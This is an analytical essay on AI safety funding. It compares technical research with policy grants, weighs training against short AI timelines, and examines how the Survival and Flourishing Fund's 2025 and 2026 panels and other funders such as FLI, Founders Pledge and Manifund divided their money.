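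Michael Dickens, an individual donor who publishes his reasoning at length, reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. In *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), he saw a "disturbingly high probability" that alignment research (research on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) would not finish before superintelligent AI arrives. Dickens wants a global ban on building superintelligent AI until somebody has proven it safe, and a ban doesn't need a finished alignment method. In the two-step model, his estimate would instead favor more research, because it makes finishing the method the unlikely step.

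A ban adds a second path to safety. If a lasting halt has probability p, the total chance becomes p + (1 − p) × 0.12. Raising p from zero to an illustrative 0.05 adds 0.044, more than either of the other improvements. But this calculation counts every halt as a success, and a halt that ends before researchers have a method only delays the problem. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens doesn't expect the plan to work and calls it only "less bad than anything else". Dickens adds in the same post that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research, which would let each dollar spent on them buy more progress.

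Technical funders can accept the two-step model and still disagree. They can point out that a percentage point of progress in research doesn't cost the same as one in policy. In the illustrative case, a research grant does as much good as a policy grant of the same size if the money that raises adoption by 0.05 would raise the method's chances of success by 0.15. Coefficient argues that AI progress has been raising the returns to technical work by giving safety researchers better tools and drawing in more qualified people. It admits that it was slow to act on this view and was still catching up in 2025. But it also says that AI progress has increased the political appetite for advocacy, so progress in policy may have become cheaper too.

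Their reply about rules is stronger. A law can't require companies to use a test that nobody has built. Coefficient paid for work on Cybench, which measures hacking ability, and LAB-Bench, which covers biological risks, and says that evaluators now use both to test frontier models before release. It also funded Redwood Research, which develops safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to subvert them. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have since taken up that line of work. The two-step model treats the steps as separate, but in these cases a research grant improves both. If it raises the method's chance of success by 0.05 and the chance of adoption by 0.03, the total rises from 0.12 to about 0.15, which matches the policy grant.

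Bad rules could also do harm. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, an EA Forum post that favors more policy work, warns that without people who can translate safety research into legal text, legislation may end up "delayed, weak, or industry-shaped". A weak law might require a poor test and give companies an excuse to ignore a better one. If that cut adoption of the better test from 0.2 to 0.1, again with invented figures, the overall chance would fall by half, to 0.06, and funding the work would have been worse than not spending the money.

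Dickens concedes much of this. In the 2025 post, Dickens says that nobody knows how to write regulations that would prevent extinction, and worries that one advocacy group's language about beating an adversary to advanced AI encourages an arms race. Dickens concludes that governments should stop the most dangerous development first. A technical funder could agree that nobody knows how to write such regulations, but conclude that research has to come before rules. The two positions differ more on whether governments could agree to a halt, and whether researchers could finish without one, than on how good today's rules are.

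### Training people when time may be short

Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient's field-building team, sets out the usual argument for training in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). The argument is that spending a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their career is likely to produce far more work than spending that time on direct work yourself. Bergal says this depends on how good your own work would have been and how easily you can persuade people as talented as you. Bergal thinks persuasion works reliably, based largely on surveys of people in the field, and would like many new recruits at research and policy organizations to work on field-building instead.

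But the newcomer's work comes later, and it may be worth less if AI has already transformed the world by then or governments have settled the important rules. Let h be the yearly rate at which work loses value for these reasons. Work done L years from now is worth e^(−hL) times as much as work done today, so training that leads to work after L years is the better grant only if it produces more than e^(hL) times as much work as the same money would buy now. If L is 2 and h is 0.3, for example, that factor is about 1.8.

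The table gives the factor for other illustrative values. Its second column converts h into a belief about AI timelines, assuming that only the arrival of transformative AI makes later work worthless.

| Yearly loss rate h | Median wait for transformative AI | Payoff after 6 months | After 2 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 years | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
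| 1.0 | 8 months | 1.6 | 7.4 | 148 |

Five-year training, such as a doctorate, is clearly worth funding in the first row and not worth funding in the last. A six-month program is defensible in all three rows. Two funders with the same opinion of a doctoral program could therefore make opposite decisions about it because one expects transformative AI several years earlier than the other.

Counting a newcomer's whole career, as Bergal's example does, also affects the comparison. Suppose that training one person costs as much as employing an experienced researcher for a year, that the newcomer becomes equally good after two years, and that someone else pays their salary after that. The newcomer's future career is then worth about twice the researcher's year at h = 0.3, but only about a fifth of it at h = 1.0. If the newcomer were ready after six months, the two would be nearly equal even at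 h = 1.0. These numbers are again illustrative, but they show why people who agree with Bergal about multiplication can still disagree about speed.

In the comments, one person who expected AI to overtake top human experts in 2028 thought perhaps half the people starting in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with frontier systems in research ability. This commenter would already give less priority to recruiting complete beginners. If half the newcomers contributed nothing, the others would have to produce twice as much, and the required factor of 1.8 would become 3.6. Someone replied that many people, including some university students, start doing useful work within a year of getting involved. Another commenter thought the objection missed the point, arguing that very little of the field's impact comes from research and much more comes from helping people understand the situation.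 On that view, newcomers can be useful even if AI does better research than they do. The dispute over training therefore depends partly on the dispute over research and policy.

Older arguments for building the field assumed more time. In a 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that growing the field and setting its direction are worth more early on, and that direct work is worth more later. He was thinking of a timescale of decades, while many funders in 2026 are planning on a timescale of years.

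Funders who explained how shorter timelines had changed their plans discussed spending sooner and creating new grantees, rather than simply moving money from training to direct work. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that many experts, and the head of its AI safety grantmaking, now think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they had expected, possibly within a few years. It argues that money is worth more now than in two years because organizations need time to hire and plan. In its May post, Coefficient said that shorter timelines had led it to spend more effort creating new grantees, because it hadn't received good applications for many critical gaps. When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, it cited Nan Ransohoff's view that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether the field gets big enough in time, and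 called this a plausible argument for spending early.

This is consistent with the table because the two comparisons are different. Short timelines weaken the case for founding an organization rather than doing direct work today, but strengthen the case for founding it today rather than in two years. Coefficient, like EA Funds, also expects a lot of new money, which an organization founded now could use later.

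*We need unhobbled donors* (2026), by someone who works on AI safety policy and field-building, applies the same urgency to politics. The post argued before the US midterm elections that money would do much less once political opportunities had passed, and that the first groups to frame an issue shape what everybody else does. It recommended spending early on both training and campaigns. It also treated an Anthropic stock listing as fairly distant, but Anthropic has since listed. If its employees start giving sooner than the post expected, small donors have less time to act first, though new organizations must still exist before large donors can fund them.

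A funder doesn't have to plan around a single date. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive and that this should affect how people plan, especially as a group. Uncertainty about timing counts against slow projects less than it might seem to. Suppose a funder thinks h is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.0. The funder should average the value of the later work in the two cases, which means a two-year payoff would need to be 2.1 times as large. Averaging the rates instead gives 0.55 and a factor of 3.0, which is too high because the work keeps most of its value if AI is slow. Coefficient hedges in a similar way. One of its teams plans specifically for transformative AI within a few years, while the others, each covering a theme, spread their bets across different timelines.

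### Spreading money over several views

Spreading money across areas makes sense only under certain conditions. Suppose a funder with $3m thinks there is a 60% chance that only technical research matters and a 40% chance that only policy does. If every million spent on the right area does 10 units of good, the funder should put everything into research, for an expected 18 units. Moving $1m to policy would lower that to 16.

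If returns diminish, the first million spent in the right area might do 10 units of good, the second 5 and the third 2. Putting all three million into research then has an expected value of 10.2, while putting two million into research and one into policy has an expected value of 13. All of these figures are illustrative. The case for spreading grants across areas depends on how quickly the best opportunities in one area run out.

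Diminishing returns may not give a small fund a reason to split its money between areas. An extra million barely changes the returns in a field that receives hundreds of millions, so the fund can reasonably put everything into whichever area other funders have neglected. A funder who makes only policy grants could therefore still think research deserves most of the field's money. Ord's point about planning as a group applies here, because the balance that matters is the whole field's.

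Jack Lewars, who runs a donor advisory firm, wants several large funders instead of one. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues that Coefficient's size leaves many grantees dependent on a single program officer's judgment, so whatever that officer overlooks becomes a gap in the field. It also argues that organizations ask what Coefficient will think before they choose a strategy, and that one institution is unlikely to be good at both $100,000 and $100m grants. Lewars admits a conflict of interest, since more independent donors would mean more potential clients. But Coefficient makes some of the same points against itself, and says it was glad that AISTOF was making its own technical grants when Coefficient was slow to make them.

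Lewars also takes the main objection seriously. When any funder can act alone, a harmful project needs only one backer, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose, for illustration, that each funder judges independently and has a 5% chance of mistakenly approving a harmful project. The project then gets money 5% of the time with one funder, 23% with five, and 54% with fifteen. Having several independent funders also helps good projects. If each funder has a 40% chance of wrongly turning one down, all five do so only 1% of the time. Which effect matters more depends on how much damage a bad project could do. Lewars replies that the field would gain at most about fifteen large funders, and that they could compare notes. That should prevent some mistakes, but the funders will also start to agree with each other, which removes part of the benefit of having separate funders.

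A single donor can also spread decisions over several people. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* compares ordinary foundations with SFF's S-process, in which recommenders compete to convince the donor, so people with different views can each get their favorites funded. A foundation's staff share a reputation and may present a united front to the donor, whereas outsiders with different worldviews have reasons to criticize one another's choices. The post also notes that outsiders who serve for a few months can't easily follow a grantee over time and may recommend whatever they think the donor wants. A commenter added that such outsiders can't decide that a project should exist and then look for someone to run it.

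### Betting on rare successes

EA Funds' tolerance of failure rests on an argument known as hits-based giving, in which a few large successes do enough good to justify all the other grants. Suppose ten safe grants each do 2 units of good, for a total of 20, while ten risky grants each have a 5% chance of doing 100 units, for an average total of 50. A funder who cares only about the average should choose the risky grants, even though there is about a 60% chance that all ten will fail.

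This makes such a funder hard to judge by results. If the true chance of success were 1% instead of 5%, the ten risky grants would be worth only 10 on average, and the funder should have chosen the safe ones. All ten would fail about 90% of the time, which is only one and a half times as likely as with a 5% chance. A donor who saw ten failures in a row would therefore learn very little about whether the risky grants were a good choice.

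*We need unhobbled donors* argues that small funders are better placed to take these risks, because a bad bet by a very large funder can damage the reputation of everything else it supports. It recommends early projects, political groups whose donors get no tax deduction, and public campaigns. It also suggests that large funders should pay something back to whoever gave a successful project its first grant. This would also help with displacement, since a small donor would lose less by going first.

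Coefficient's account of 2026 weakens part of this case because it suggests that large funders can move quickly and help start new organizations. Coefficient recently approved $160m for Resolution, a new alignment research organization. It also approved $10m to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, only 12 days after the first conversation. The grants that large funders still leave to others are probably smaller or more awkward for them to make. The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to be below $150,000, a size many institutions don't handle, and Coefficient says that some conservative policy groups may not suit Good Ventures.

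The hits-based argument also assumes that a failed grant loses only the money, but some failures do harm. Bergal accepts that field-building can misrepresent important ideas, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or give influence to people who make the field worse, though Bergal thinks the good has outweighed the harm so far. If each risky grant in the example also had a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm, its average value would fall from 5 to zero. Funders considering grants for a protest group or a lawsuit against an AI company often disagree about the expected harm, even if they agree on how much good a success would do.

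## How separate panels divided money among the same applicants

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, three panels chose from largely the same applicants, in the same months and with the same software. Jaan Tallinn paid for all the grants. The panels recommended $34.33m in total, about $29m of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

This is nearly a controlled comparison, but the recommenders could read each other's notes and discuss applicants, and the software combined their answers in a way that tends to make their grants differ more.

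### From value curves to grants

Recommenders draw a value curve for each applicant, which shows how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. Most curves slope downwards.

The software then lets the recommenders take turns. On each turn, it gives a small sum ($1,000 in one earlier round) to the applicant to whom that recommender most values giving another dollar, given what the applicant has already received from everyone. Strong support from one recommender therefore helps an applicant more than broad approval does. SFF intended this, and warns that the resulting grants don't represent the recommenders' "average" opinion.

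Tallinn also draws curves, but for recommenders instead of applicants. Each curve shows how much Tallinn values letting a recommender direct another dollar, so the curves largely determine each recommender's budget. Tallinn could adjust the curves during the round and change the final grants.

A simulated thirteenth participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, also had its own money to allocate. Its curves are an equally weighted average of the twelve real recommenders' curves. This gives another chance to applicants that many people like moderately, which can do badly when recommenders take turns.

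### How much Tallinn trusted each track

The Main Track had six recommenders. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares both came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The others were the podcaster Nathan Labenz, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two anonymous members. The Freedom Track had the AI ethicist Nell Watson, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, and one anonymous member. The Fairness Track had the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the computer scientist Bálint Gyevnár, and Irene Solaiman, who works on AI policy.

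| Track | Recommenders | Estimate before the round | Recommended | Per recommender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main | 6 | $6m–12m | $14.97m | $2.5m |
| Freedom | 3 | $2m–4m | $13.99m | $4.7m |
| Fairness | 3 | $2m–4m | $1.80m | $0.6m |
| Synthetic average | Simulated | None | $3.58m | |

The total was well above SFF's estimate of $10m–20m, but that is normal. SFF reports in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* that six of its ten general rounds from 2019 to 2024 exceeded their estimates. The split between the tracks is more surprising. The Main Track directed 49% of the three tracks' money, the Freedom Track 45% and the Fairness Track 6%. If Tallinn had given every recommender the same budget, the shares would have been 50%, 25% and 25%.

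The tracks didn't divide the applicants by value, so the gap between their totals may not mean that Tallinn cares more about freedom than about fairness. Applicants could flag their work as relevant to freedom, fairness or both. Those that flagged freedom received $11.82m from all the tracks together, including $10.71m for applications that flagged both values. So at least $2.2m of the Freedom Track's money went to applicants that hadn't flagged freedom. Applicants that flagged only fairness received $3.6m, twice the Fairness Track's total. SFF says that recommenders substantially crossed the boundaries between tracks, which makes the distinction less meaningful.

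A better explanation is that Tallinn trusted the three people on the Freedom Track, or liked what they wanted to fund. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Watson and Mowshowitz on the same track a year earlier, so Tallinn had already seen a round of their choices. The Freedom Track directed about $3.4m of $19.4m, or 17%, in 2024, and its share rose to 41% in 2025. The Fairness Track also had a returning member, Solaiman, but its share fell from 13% to 5%.

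Budgets can also reflect effort. Zach Stein-Perlman, a recommender in the 2026 round, writes in *SFF is very suboptimal* that funders set each recommender's budget only at the end, and that the budget is indirectly correlated with how much time the recommender spends. A panel that finds few applicants worth funding will also direct less money, whatever the funder thinks of the panel. This may have happened to the Fairness Track, because many SFF applicants worry mainly about human extinction. The size of the Freedom Track's total is therefore good evidence that Tallinn wanted to fund the same things as its members, but much weaker evidence about why.

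### Grantees on which the tracks differed

The table gives the amounts for seven grantees in thousands of dollars. The last column shows how much of each grantee's total was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if the grantee raises money from other donors.

| Grantee | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic average | Matching pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,392 |
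| PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 994 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1,245 | 26 | 0 | 40 | 500 |
| SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research institute | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 696 |
| FAR.AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 719 |
| Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI behavior | 477 | 441 | 0 | 216 | 928 |

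The Freedom Track gave MIRI 34 times as much as the Main Track did, but this ratio may overstate how much the two panels disagreed. Two of the Main Track's six members worked at MIRI. In an earlier round, recommenders with a conflict of interest could answer questions about a group but couldn't fund it. If the same rule applied in 2025, the Main Track's $46,000 came from at most four people, and the two members most likely to value MIRI highly couldn't fund it. The other four also had less reason to fund MIRI once the Freedom Track was doing so.

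Matching pledges also make the panels harder to compare. Applicants chose their own matching rate, and the software boosted those that accepted a pledge because their grants would bring in other people's money. MIRI chose one to one, so it had to raise $1,392,000 elsewhere to collect the same amount from Tallinn. PIBBSS took all but $20,000 of its money on the same terms. SecureDNA, the Main Track's second-largest grantee, took no pledge. The Freedom Track's recommenders may therefore have been less keen on MIRI and PIBBSS than the dollar amounts suggest, although the software would have boosted those applicants for any recommender.

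GovAI and FAR.AI received most of their money from the synthetic average, which gave 42% of its total to them and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. This could reflect broad but mild support, but GovAI and FAR.AI had also chosen the lowest matching rate, at which SFF pays 25 cents for each outside dollar. GovAI had to raise about $2.8m to collect its $696,000. That rate presumably also gave the two the largest boost, because it brings in the most outside money per dollar from Tallinn. The Main Track may have given GovAI nothing because its members thought little of the institute, or because they expected others to fund it.

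The Main and Freedom tracks each gave 3.2% of their money to Palisade. Both also gave large amounts to the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI ($958,000 from Main and $584,000 from Freedom), and to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank ($402,000 and $355,000).

### How far the choices overlapped

These grantees are extreme cases, so it helps to compare whole portfolios. One way is to take each grantee's share of the two tracks' totals, keep the smaller share, and add up the results for all grantees:

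overlap = sum over grantees of the smaller of the two shares

MIRI received 0.3% of the Main Track's money and 11.2% of the Freedom Track's, so it adds 0.3 points. Palisade adds 3.2. Two identical portfolios would score 100%, and two portfolios with no grantee in common would score zero. Applied to the 88 grants in SFF's table, the calculation gives:

| Pair of tracks | Overlap |
| --- | --- |
| Main and Freedom | 31.7% |
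| Main and Fairness | 10.4% |
| Freedom and Fairness | 6.7% |

Even the two tracks that agreed most put only about a third of their money in the same places. Nearly half of that shared money went to five grantees: the AI Policy Institute, Palisade, the Foundation for American Innovation, RAND's technology and security center, and the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. All five try to inform officials or the public about AI, so the tracks agreed most on groups of this kind rather than on any particular line of technical research.

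The Main and Freedom tracks seem to have disagreed less about whom to support than about how much to give. Both gave something to 46 of the 88, and those 46 received 78% of the Main Track's money and 81% of the Freedom Track's. Some of these grants were tiny, such as the Main Track's $12,000 for PIBBSS. But 21 grantees received at least $50,000 from each track, and together they received 57% of the Main Track's money and 35% of the Freedom Track's.

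### Why low overlap exaggerates disagreement

An invented example shows how taking turns can lead people who nearly agree to fund different groups. Two recommenders have $100,000 each and are considering a testing group and a law group. The first values the testing group's first dollar at 10 and the law group's at 9, and the second reverses those values. For both recommenders, the value of giving a group another dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero when that group has received $200,000.

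Working alone, each recommender would give about $58,000 to their favorite group and $42,000 to the other, and the overlap would be 84%. When they take turns, the first gives a little to the testing group and the second gives the same amount to the law group. The two groups are then equally well funded, so each recommender still prefers their favorite. This repeats until the first recommender has given $100,000 to the testing group and the second has given $100,000 to the law group. The overlap is zero, although the recommenders differ by only a tenth on the value of each group's first dollar.

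This may explain part of the contrast between MIRI and SecureDNA. If the Freedom Track slightly preferred MIRI and the Main Track slightly preferred SecureDNA, neither had much reason to fund the other's choice. Funders on Lightcone Commons share the cost of a project they both want, so similar opinions should produce much more visible overlap there.

The Fairness Track's low scores are also partly due to its budget of only $1.8m. A panel with little money funds only its favorites, while one with more can fund applicants further down its list. Still, the Main Track funded 12 of the Fairness Track's 21 grantees, and the Freedom Track funded 15.

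Recommenders also didn't evaluate every proposal. In comments under Stein-Perlman's post, staff of Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) said that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and could claim the ones they wanted to investigate. The 2025 round had about 120 proposals. If each recommender had picked 50 at random, a panel of three would have missed about a fifth of the proposals. Recommenders picked by interest, so the proposals a panel skipped were less random, but a zero in the table can still mean that nobody on the panel looked closely at the proposal.

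The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) estimates where more money would have gone if the budget had been larger. Two charities that narrowly missed the list of grants, Manifold for Charity and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, would have received $580,000 and $360,000 of the next $5m. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had been recommended $548,000 and would have received another $1.21m if the budget had grown by $15m. MIRI would have received only $160,000 more, so no track would have added much to the amount it already had. These estimates don't show what the Main Track's members would have given MIRI if the Freedom Track hadn't existed.

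Open objections were also rare. SFF let recommenders publicly disown a grant, and they did so for only two of the 88. Two or more recommenders disowned the grant to Ovelle Bio, a fertility biotechnology company that received $559,000 from the Main Track, and at least one disowned a $30,000 grant to Zig Zag Technology. Objecting in public is awkward, so recommenders probably disliked more grants than these two, but very few of the disagreements between tracks can have been strong enough to make someone disown a grant.

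Other features of the process would also make the tracks look more alike than if the panels had been independent. The recommenders discussed applicants and read each other's notes, so one panel's enthusiasm for an applicant could influence another panel. Tallinn also invited all the recommenders, and people Tallinn would never invite might have chosen very different applicants. These effects are harder to measure than the effect of taking turns.

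A better test would split each track's recommenders into two groups and compare their allocations. If two halves of the Main Track also overlapped by only 30%, the gap between the Main and Freedom tracks would not be evidence of what distinguishes them. SFF publishes totals only by track, so a track's total could mostly reflect one well-funded member. But its rules let recommenders publish their own value curves, as long as they protect colleagues who want anonymity and respect applicants' privacy. Comparing those curves would avoid the effect of taking turns.

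### Curves that misstated what people thought

The comparison also assumes that the curves reflect what the recommenders meant. Stein-Perlman's post, written in July 2026 while the year's round was still open, gives reasons to doubt this. One experienced recommender had drawn curves in which giving any applicant more than $1.7m added no value. After Stein-Perlman disagreed, the recommender changed the curves so that some applicants could use more. Stein-Perlman believes there were several such cases, most of them subtler.

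An endpoint that is too low distorts smaller grants as well. If the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $1.7m, a dollar given after the first $850,000 is worth half as much as the first dollar. If the line ends at $5m, that same dollar is worth 83% as much as the first. A recommender who carelessly set the endpoint at $1.7m would shift money from large organizations to small ones.

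Another recommender, who thought they might be the person in the example, commented that their choice had made more sense in context, but endorsed the whole post. This makes the example less clear-cut, though the endorsement supports the wider complaint.

The complaint about matching pledges affects the 2025 results more directly. Stein-Perlman suspects that several recommenders' curves for pledges, and perhaps everyone's, didn't reflect their views, partly because some recommenders left the settings at their defaults. Recommenders in the 2026 round learned the details only at the end. In 2025 pledges were new and recommenders had even less experience with them, yet pledges made up $9.7m of that round's $34.33m. MIRI's and PIBBSS's totals, the two largest in the Freedom Track's column, are mostly pledges and so are among the least reliable.

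SFC's staff corrected several other points. They said that recommenders did divide up the proposals, that SFC does interview its users, and that the software keeps a record of every edit. They checked that record and found one note that had reverted to an older version and three that had lost text. They admitted that SFC's software sometimes has bugs and promised to collect feedback after the round. Their comment didn't address the claim that some curves misrepresented recommenders' views.

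Stein-Perlman isn't a neutral critic. He has since become an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, and he hopes in the post that SFF's funders will move to that platform if it works better. But he also calls SFF's grants moderately good, and guesses that they achieve more than half of what a better system could have with the same money. He also says that SFF keeps its grants responsive to its funders' views, which supports treating the track totals as evidence of Tallinn's views.

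### The 2026 round

In 2026 the Freedom Track became the largest track. Manifund reports that recommendations in the main round totaled $63.13m across 115 grants: $31.22m from the Freedom Track, $13.49m from the Main Track, $8.02m from the Fairness Track and $10.40m from the synthetic average. These figures include SFF's downward revisions and exclude some grants that recommenders supported but SFC did not facilitate.

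SFF had again estimated $2m–4m for the Freedom Track, even though it had directed $13.99m the year before. The estimate didn't account for the previous year's result, so it can't have been a careful forecast, and the gap between it and the outcome is weak evidence of a change of mind during the round.

Tallinn was the only funder when SFF opened the round with its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Moskovitz joined later and is paying $29.03m. Tallinn is paying $34.10m, almost exactly the size of the whole 2025 round, so Moskovitz's money accounts for nearly all the growth. There is no obvious sign that it displaced Tallinn's, although Tallinn might have planned to give more.

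With two funders, the track totals no longer show what either of them believes. Tallinn's share of the Freedom Track could be anywhere from $2.2m, if all of Moskovitz's money went through it, to the track's entire total, which would be most of what Tallinn gave.

The Main Track directed 43.6% of Tallinn's money in 2025, but its share must have fallen to 39.6% or less in 2026. An unchanged share would have been $14.9m, which is more than the Main Track directed for Tallinn and Moskovitz together. If it directed any of Moskovitz's money, its share of Tallinn's was below 39.6%.

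## What the grant records show

SFF publishes the recipient and amount of almost every grant it recommends, so readers can add up how much money goes to each kind of work. Other funders are harder to compare because many publish recipients without amounts or totals without recipients.

### Sorting grants by type of work

SFF gave an estimated $29.4m of its $34.2m in 2025 to AI. This is the midpoint between a minimum of $28.2m and a maximum of $30.6m. The minimum counts only grants to groups that clearly worked on AI, while the maximum adds the whole grants of groups that did only some AI work.

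The same method can separate grants for technical research, policy and advocacy, field-building, and other work, such as biosecurity, longevity and general forecasting. A grant's category depends on the specific purpose the funder gives or, if there is none, on the grantee's work as a whole. A grant counts towards a category's minimum only if it clearly pays mainly for that kind of work. If the funder gives no specific purpose and the grantee does several kinds of work, the whole grant counts towards the maximum for each kind and towards no minimum.

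FAR.AI is an example of an ambiguous grantee. SFF recommended $919,000 for its general support in 2025. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the group announced plans to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers, open a technical governance division, support over 20 fellows a year and hold more workshops. General support can pay for any of these, so the $919,000 counts towards the maximums for technical research, policy and field-building, though SFF's recommenders may have cared only about the research. Founders Pledge also gave FAR.AI $500,000 specifically for tests of whether models manipulate people, which is clearly technical research.

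The results below are ranges because midpoints can overcount grants. A grant that fits three categories would add half its value to each category's midpoint, or one and a half times its value in total.

### SFF's lean towards policy

SFF describes nearly all its grants as general support, so the coding depends on what each group mainly does. For five little-known grantees that isn't clear, and their $1.19m counts towards all four maximums. Applied to the 88 grants that SFF recommended in 2025, the rule gives:

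| Type of work | Minimum | Maximum | Share of $34.33m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical research | $4.4m | $9.5m | 13–28% |
| Policy and advocacy | $13.3m | $21.2m | 39–62% |
| Field-building | $2.4m | $8.3m | 7–24% |
| Other | $4.6m | $8.6m | 13–25% |

Even the minimum for policy is well above the maximum for technical research. Other people would code some grants differently. The most important case is MIRI, which did technical research for years before it took up campaigning. If MIRI were treated as ambiguous between technical and policy, the minimum for policy would fall to $11.7m and the maximum for technical research would rise to $11.1m, so policy would still be slightly ahead. If RAND's center were treated as ambiguous too, the two ranges would overlap.

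The eight largest grants make up a third of the money.

| Grantee | Amount | Category | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project | $2.04m | Policy or other | Its forecasts influence the policy debate, but forecasting isn't research on rules |
| AI Policy Institute | $1.64m | Policy | Uses polls to show officials what voters think about AI |
| MIRI | $1.61m | Policy | Campaigns for an international halt |
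| SecureDNA | $1.50m | Other | Works on biosecurity |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1.31m | Field-building | Runs the LessWrong forum and the Lighthaven event venue |
| Palisade Research | $1.13m | Technical or policy | Tests models, then uses the results to warn officials and the public |
| RAND's technology and security center | $1.02m | Policy | Does policy research |
| PIBBSS | $1.01m | Technical or field-building | Runs fellowships and does research |

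None of the eight grants is clearly for technical research. Policy received between $4.3m and $7.4m of this money, and technical research received between $0 and $2.1m.

The difference is smaller if you count grants instead of dollars. Of the 88 grants, 26 are clearly for policy and 18 clearly for technical research, but the policy grants average $510,000 and the technical ones $246,000. Several of the technical grants went to individual researchers or very small teams, which can't easily use as much money as a think tank can. SFF's recommenders may therefore have liked technical work more than the totals suggest. They could also have left the larger technical groups for Coefficient Giving to fund, though one recommender says they rarely think about displacement.

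The 2026 grants suggest that the lean towards policy may not last. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant database, three of the year's eight largest recipients do mainly technical work: Atlas Computing ($2.78m), METR ($2.20m) and the AI Alignment Foundation ($1.85m). Tallinn is paying $4.6m of that money, so Moskovitz's arrival can't fully explain the change. MIRI, the AI Policy Institute and RAND's center, which received $4.3m between them in 2025, aren't in the 2026 list. The list doesn't show whether they applied, and the fund's recommenders supported some applications that Survival and Flourishing Corp then declined to facilitate.

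The database also shows how the two donors split each grant. Moskovitz is paying $771,000 of FAR.AI's $875,000. Coefficient Giving, which he also funds, was already one of FAR.AI's principal supporters, so his money is reaching the same group by two routes. This may be deliberate, or it may be that nobody checked for displacement.

### FLI's eight grants and its accounts

The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page lists eight grants totaling $7.08m. The third largest, $1m to the media company HITRECORD for films and other content about AI's risks, is clearly public communication. The two largest are harder to classify. CARMA, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, received $2.3m for research and for advocacy based on it. The other $1.95m went to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose mission the Future of Life Institute describes as shaping policy, promoting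 research and building a community.

The other five grants ranged from $129,000 to $550,000 and totalled $1.83m. Three fund public or political work: an investigation of the AI industry and its relationship with governments, a faith-informed initiative in Utah, and a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project. Another funds a fellowship that starts people on AI policy careers in Europe, and the last funds hopeful visions of the future. Policy and advocacy therefore received between $1.7m and $6.8m of the $7.08m, and technical research received at most $2.3m.

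However, this list is only a small part of what FLI gave. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which its auditors approved in June 2026, record $26.7m in grants to charitable organizations, nearly four times the list's total. FLI describes the list as covering "some of the institutional grants" and says that many others came from requests for proposals, which have their own pages. FLI also has a separate page, published in July 2025, for an $80,300 grant to Formation Research that is not on the list.

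The missing $19.6m could easily reverse this finding. If all of it went to technical research, that category could make up as much as 82% of FLI's grants. FLI has paid for a lot of academic research, so we can't assume that the other grants resemble the eight.

FLI's own programs are better evidence of what it believes. They cost $17.6m in 2025, including $5.8m for marketing and communications, nearly as much as the eight listed grants combined. One donor supplied 99% of FLI's revenue, but the accounts record no donor restrictions on the money, so FLI was formally free to spend the marketing budget on research grants. Its choice to spend it on communication fits its stated aim of influencing public opinion.

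### Technical work for political ends

Founders Pledge made five AI grants in the first half of 2026, totaling $1.16m. Besides the $500,000 for FAR.AI, it gave $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month program of manipulation tests and $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, which has built a common format for test results. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $100,000 to publicly defend Britain's AI Security Institute. The remaining $301,600 went to Future Matters, which coordinates about 130 organizations that would otherwise respond separately to events such as a major model release.

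The rule sorts grants by the work done, so about 66% of this money counts as technical research. Between 9% and 34% counts as policy, depending on whether Future Matters is classed as policy or field-building. But Founders Pledge funded the tests mainly so that regulators could use them, and if the grants were sorted by purpose, almost all of them would be policy grants. A funder that thinks enforcement is the bottleneck, as Founders Pledge does, can therefore still make mostly technical grants.

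Manifund's regrantors often publish their reasons for a grant next to its amount. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants made between spring 2025 and June 2026, worth $2.0m in total. The twenty best-funded projects received $1.54m. Of that, 25–39% was for technical research, 7–43% for policy, 13–32% for field-building and 1–40% for other work.

These ranges are wide mainly because of Forethought, a research group that received $365,000 from five regrantors. Its work on how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI is partly research on rules and partly broader strategy. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave $200,000 after asking Forethought to apply, and described its value as high-level thinking about what people should do.

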